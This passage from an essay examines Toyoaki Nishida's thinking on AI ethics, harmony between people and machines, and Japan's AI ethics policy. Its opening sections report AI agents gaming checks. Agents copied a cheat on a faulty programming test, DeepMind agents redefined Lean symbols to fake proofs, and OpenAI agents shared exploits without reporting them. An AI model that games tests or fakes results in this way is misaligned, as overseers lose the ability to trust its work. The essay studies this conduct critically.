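These results complicate Article 9, which treats compliance as something an AI either can or cannot do. The same model, given the same instructions forbidding the trick, mostly obeyed them when alone but mostly disobeyed them after seeing someone else get away with it. An examiner who tested the model by itself would have admitted it to society, where it would have started cheating. Any serious test for membership would have to place the AI among others, including some that break the rules.

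The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

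Nishida's argument for letting AI speak has some experimental support. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to two after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. But the experiments only tested agents influencing other agents, while Nishida's argument was about a person working with an AI.

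In a case at Google DeepMind, agents acted without an experimenter supplying the warnings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes while looking for good techniques. According to the technology site tbreak, the group had legitimately solved 37 problems, then faked solutions to the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, checking the fakes, warning others, filing complaints and proposing stronger verification.

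That is a higher share than the 14% who cheated, and it is the sort of conduct Nishida was hoping for, but it is not universal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits through a message board in 2026, and reports no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others. It suggests that the agents most likely to find the board were those already looking for ways to cheat.

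The DeepMind whistleblowers could say what they liked, a freedom Nishida was willing to grant in 2017, but they had no tools to enforce anything, and the fake proofs kept spreading. To stop the cheating themselves, they would have needed some power to decide, which Nishida had left as an open question.

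## Nishida's writing on AI in society and on harmony between people and machines

While Nishida sat on the Ethics Committee, he was supervising a large public research programme that aimed to bring computers into harmony with people. According to the programme's official page, JST's *Creation of Human-Harmonized Information Technology for Convivial Society*, Yoh'ichi Tohkura of the National Institute of Informatics launched it in 2009 and led it until December 2013. Nishida then took over. JST chose 17 teams from 223 proposals and funded each for a little over five years. *Human-Harmonized Information Technology, Volume 1* (Nishida, 2016) presented the work of nine teams and the thinking behind the programme. A second volume covered the other eight a year later.

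### What harmony meant in the laboratory

Tohkura divided history into five stages according to what people used information for. Hunters used it to find food and avoid danger, and farmers used it to share knowledge about crops. In industrial society it helped people become better off, and in the information society it came to support daily life in general. In the last stage, the "convivial society", people will use it to live in harmony and be creative. In *Epilog*, the closing chapter of the second volume, Nishida (2017) placed the present in a transition he called the AI-supported society, where software agents stand between people and the services they use.

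Nishida used "harmony" to mean that a machine should not only be easy to use but also perceive what the people around it are doing, fit its behaviour to theirs, and leave them more capable than before. He described this last aim in terms of "human potential", a person's power to keep pursuing a goal while maintaining relationships with others, and "social potential", which includes a society's generosity, diversity and support for its members. Neither has a unit of measurement, so the teams measured narrower things.

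Takayuki Kanda's team put robots in public places such as shopping malls. The researchers modelled how pedestrians walk, slow down, stop to look or lose interest. They then programmed the robots to avoid collisions, prevent congestion and escape from children who mistreated them. In one trial, a robot handing out flyers succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the average human distributor. In another, 96.6% of visitors said a robot that gave directions had provided good service.

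These results are strong evidence for the robots' manners but weaker evidence of harmony, because the advertiser wants people to take the flyer, while the pedestrian may only want to get past. Robots are also more of a novelty than students handing out flyers, which may have affected the results.

Kazuya Takeda's team studied drivers who trust automation too much. It combined a model of where drivers look with a model of how they operate the car to detect risky lane changes. When a system detects that a driver is relying on it too heavily, harmony may require it to disturb the driver, even if the driver is content.

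### Companions and dependence

Hiroshi Ishiguro's team built Telenoid, a remote-controlled robot with a deliberately minimal human form, and Hugvie, a person-shaped cushion that works as a phone. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell significantly in people who talked through such huggable devices. The team also tried Telenoid in elderly care.

These devices have a human being at the other end. Nishida was more worried about machines that offer company by themselves. He took up the psychologist Sherry Turkle's point that people can feel accompanied by such machines even though the machines don't understand them, and added that people are vulnerable to loneliness "and hence to artificial togetherness".

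Even so, he proposed a "companion agent" as the next step. It would stay with one person for years, protect them from threats among the many online services, and help them contribute to society. He borrowed ten rules for artificial companions from the dialogue researcher David Traum, including "Do what I want!" and "Do understand the situation". Nishida thought such a relationship could survive mistakes but might not survive an insult or a betrayal. He also wrote that designers must preserve the user's human potential, even if that ends the companionship.

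That last condition is his best answer to Turkle, and the hardest to meet. A company that earns money from the time people spend with an agent has little reason to build one that leaves when it should. Nishida did not say who would decide that a companionship had become harmful, and a lonely user may be slow to recognize the harm.

Nishida held that machines need more ethics as they gain autonomy, but he set a modest standard for companions. He classed them as what the philosopher James Moor calls implicit ethical agents, which their designers program to support good behaviour or avoid bad. Moor's explicit ethical agents can work out the best action in a dilemma. Article 9, which the society published in the same year, seems to call for something closer to an explicit agent.

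### Present and imagined dangers

In the 2017 chapter, Nishida distinguished weak AI, an intelligent tool, from strong AI, a conscious autonomous agent that he thought was on the horizon but that nobody was able to build. He believed the public's concerns came from a mixture of the two. Some concerns were pressing, such as the safety of self-driving cars whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Others were imaginary but "not innocent", because they made people anxious.

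The first volume lists more specific dangers. People may abuse new technology for illegal or malicious purposes. There may also be "responsibility flaws", because as a machine becomes more complex, neither its maker nor its owner may be able to take full responsibility for it. Nishida wanted to fill this gap when he suggested at the 2017 debate that AI be given a position like a corporation's. He also feared that people who let assistants settle their conflicts would become ignorant about ethics, and that society would come to assume that machines are infallible.

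Nishida worried most about work, because it gives people a chance to develop themselves as well as an income. He expected AI to become creative enough to make important scientific discoveries, and thought that most people might lose both their jobs and that chance. He wanted a democratic consensus on the future of work, and protection during the transition for people whose expertise was suited to the old economy.

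Nishida's *Societal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reviewed the debate under the heading of ELSI. He dated the third AI boom to about 2011 and thought it differed from earlier ones because it involved society broadly. The first volume helps explain this difference. In it, he wrote that AI was mainly an academic challenge while computers were weak and data scarce, and became socially influential only around 2010.

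In the 2018 article, Nishida considered ethical principles for those who use advanced AI as well as those who develop it, a wider group than the JSAI guidelines cover. Including users matters for responsibility flaws because a developer can test a system and state its limits, but the hospital or bank that buys it decides where to use it and how far to trust it.

### A sixth principle for AI ethics

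In 2020 Nishida, Nicolas Berberich and Shoko Suzuki proposed harmony as an ethical principle for AI in general. They built on work by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who had condensed the many published lists of AI principles into five: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which covers how a system works and who is responsible for it. The original lists came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies. Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki wanted to add harmony as a sixth principle that reflected East Asian thought.

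They trace the idea of harmony to music. The notes C and G sound good together because their frequencies are in a ratio of about three to two, so the harmony lies in the relationship between them. Confucius applied the idea to relationships between people. Harmony in the Confucian tradition depends on difference, and Confucian scholars distinguish it from both complete agreement and unprincipled compromise. The Japanese version is *wa*, which Prince Shotoku told people to value in the first article of his constitution of 604.

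The three, however, chose a German word for the skill that produces harmony: *Takt*, which means both a musical beat and tact. The philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart used it for a teacher's sense of when to speak and when to let the pupil talk. The proposal is therefore less purely East Asian than its purpose suggests. A tactful person perceives others' state and acts on it. The proposal's main novelty is that it treats how a machine deals with people as an ethical matter.

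This would change how developers design systems. They would first ask whether to use a machine at all. Software might correctly detect that a cancer treatment has failed, but the authors think using it to tell the patient would be highly tactless. Developers would also ask when a system should keep quiet, as Huang and Nishida's quiz agent did while players were talking. A shop's recommender should stop showing baby products to a woman who has had a miscarriage, or at least let her tell it to stop. A camera that checks social distancing in a pandemic could detect faces without identifying people.

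The paper argues that the existing five principles do not cover tact, because doing good and avoiding harm concern results, while tact concerns how people treat one another. This argument works well for privacy, because someone who looks through a lit window at a neighbour undressing has done wrong even if the neighbour never finds out. It works less well for the miscarriage example, where the distress is plainly a harm. Still, a developer could ask all of these questions without settling whether harmony should be a separate principle.

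They did not take sides on whether AI is a tool or a partner, although Nishida had favoured the partner view at the 2017 debate. But they insisted that machines should adapt to the human pace, and they were wary of calls to enhance people's brains to keep up with AI.

### Harmony and disagreement

Valuing harmony could favour whoever is already in charge. The paper discusses a study by Emiko Konishi and colleagues of Japanese nurses, who often disagreed with doctors or hospital rules but kept quiet because of differences in rank. It regards their silence as conformity mistaken for harmony. A nurse who practises real harmony states her view clearly, calmly and respectfully.

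This is good advice on how to object, but it does not settle whose judgement should prevail if the doctor listens politely and refuses. When interests conflict like this, the hospital needs other principles to reach a decision, such as those about the patient's welfare and consent. The paper is probably consistent with this view, since it denies that harmony can replace the other five principles. It calls harmony's tendency to avoid conflict perhaps its biggest limitation, accepts that open conflict can be a first step towards solving a problem, and says that people should not avoid giving offence at the expense of human rights.

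The danger of silencing people is greater when software does the harmonising. One of the authors' examples is a recommender that shows certain topics to some cultural groups and hides them from others to avoid offence. A member of a group that doesn't see a topic would lose out if they wanted to read about it. Unlike the nurse, this person might never learn that there was anything to object to. Elsewhere the authors say that news feeds should balance like-minded views with different ones, which would help, but they do not say whether this or avoiding offence should take priority.

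They also reject the idea of a machine that measures and maximises harmony, because they think the people involved should judge together whether there is harmony. This is a sensible limit on automation, but it would not have helped on the nurses' wards, where people who kept quiet would have looked satisfied.

The experiments they cite suggest that machines are not very good at this yet. Margaret Traeger and colleagues found that people talked more with one another when a robot in their group made vulnerable statements. But when Malte Jung and colleagues programmed a robot to repair personal attacks during a group task, it made participants more aware of the conflict. Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki take this as a sign that the robot lacked tact, though the result might reassure someone worried about suppressed dissent.

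### The charge of ethics-washing

The anthropologist James Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, accuses the Japanese government of ethics-washing, or adopting ethical principles to look responsible and delay regulation. He analysed official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviewed three experts from the committees behind the government's principles. He mainly criticises the government, but he begins with JSAI's Ethics Committee and also criticises its guidelines directly. He cites Nishida only as a co-author and does not discuss his ideas.

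ELSI began with the Human Genome Project in the United States in 1990, and Japanese policy documents have used the term since 2004. Drawing on Koichi Mikami and colleagues, Wright objects that in Japan it usually means dealing with ethical problems after engineers have decided what to build. This suits the government's vision of "Society 5.0", in which society must adapt to a future where AI and robots remove social barriers. He calls the approach conservative because it treats the risks as future ones and leaves present discrimination alone. Women made up 13.8% of the group that wrote the 2019 principles, in which the government promises a society without gender barriers.

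Wright also says that the sexism controversy over the journal's 2014 cover led directly to the Ethics Committee, after Arisa Ema lobbied for one. He cites a talk by Ema and an article by Matsuo, Nishida and other members, which are much firmer evidence for the link than the second-hand remark at the 2017 debate. Yet the guidelines do not mention sexism. This criticism is stronger than Wright makes it, because the draft code named sex among the forbidden grounds of discrimination and the committee removed the list. JSAI did report on a symposium about diversity and inclusion among AI researchers in February 2021, seven years after the cover.

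His reading of the rest of the guidelines is less convincing. He thinks JSAI treated public concern as a misunderstanding that researchers had to correct. That fits the draft code much better than the final Article 8, which tells researchers to learn from society. He also groups the guidelines with science-fiction visions that postpone ethics until machines are more advanced, but only Article 9 is about future machines. He names the novelist Taiyo Fujii as a committee member to link the committee with the government's futurism, but Matsuo's 2016 list has Satoshi Hase instead.

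Some Japanese ELSI work begins before the technology is developed. JST's Human-Information Technology Ecosystem programme, which ended in March 2024, brought people who think about society together with people who design technology. Tadashi Kobayashi (2024), who heads the JST centre that ran the programme, asks in his slides *科学技術・イノベーションと社会* (Science, Technology, Innovation and Society) who should decide what researchers may do, and whether society agrees with what they believe is good. These are statements of aims and do not show that anyone cancelled a project as a result. But JST also helped fund Wright's study, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that official money only buys support.

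Wright's complaint about technological determinism is relevant to Nishida, although Wright does not make the connection. Tohkura's five stages closely resemble those of Society 5.0, which the government adopted in 2016, seven years after the research programme began. In the first volume, Nishida called the shift in work inevitable and wrote that people would have to change themselves to suit the new order. By 2020 he and his co-authors wanted machines to adapt to people, and were asking which tasks machines should not do at all, a question a developer has to answer before building anything.

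The interviews are also a reason to be cautious about explaining Japanese policy through Japanese culture. One expert told Wright that the phrase "AI network society" reflected a Japanese way of seeing people and AI as interdependent. Another said that the communications ministry had stressed the word "network" to claim AI for itself against two rival ministries. A third said that the 2019 principles contained no specifically Japanese values, because the drafters wanted a text that both the United States and China could accept. The drafters dropped a proposed ban on military AI for the same reason.

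### Common ground and generative AI

Since ChatGPT arrived, Nishida has applied "common ground", an older idea from his research, to generative AI. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people need to share before they interact. In the 2017 chapter he wrote that without it people must spend immense effort coordinating, and that even vast amounts of data are useless unless someone organises them and connects them to the situation.

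He now teaches this to people who want to use AI in business. In an undated University of Fukuchiyama outline for a course that used ChatGPT and GPT-4, he and a colleague wrote that AI had great potential but also large risks, because it was imperfect. The university's outline for his 2026 course presents common ground as the basis for collaboration between people and generative AI. Students study small digital projects in detail and learn to judge the benefits and risks for a business.

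The idea suits language models well. They have far more general knowledge than Nishida's early agents had, but they have little information about a particular workplace until someone supplies it. For example, a model that can explain how projector screens work cannot find the switch in Lecture Room 1 unless somebody tells it or shows it where to look.
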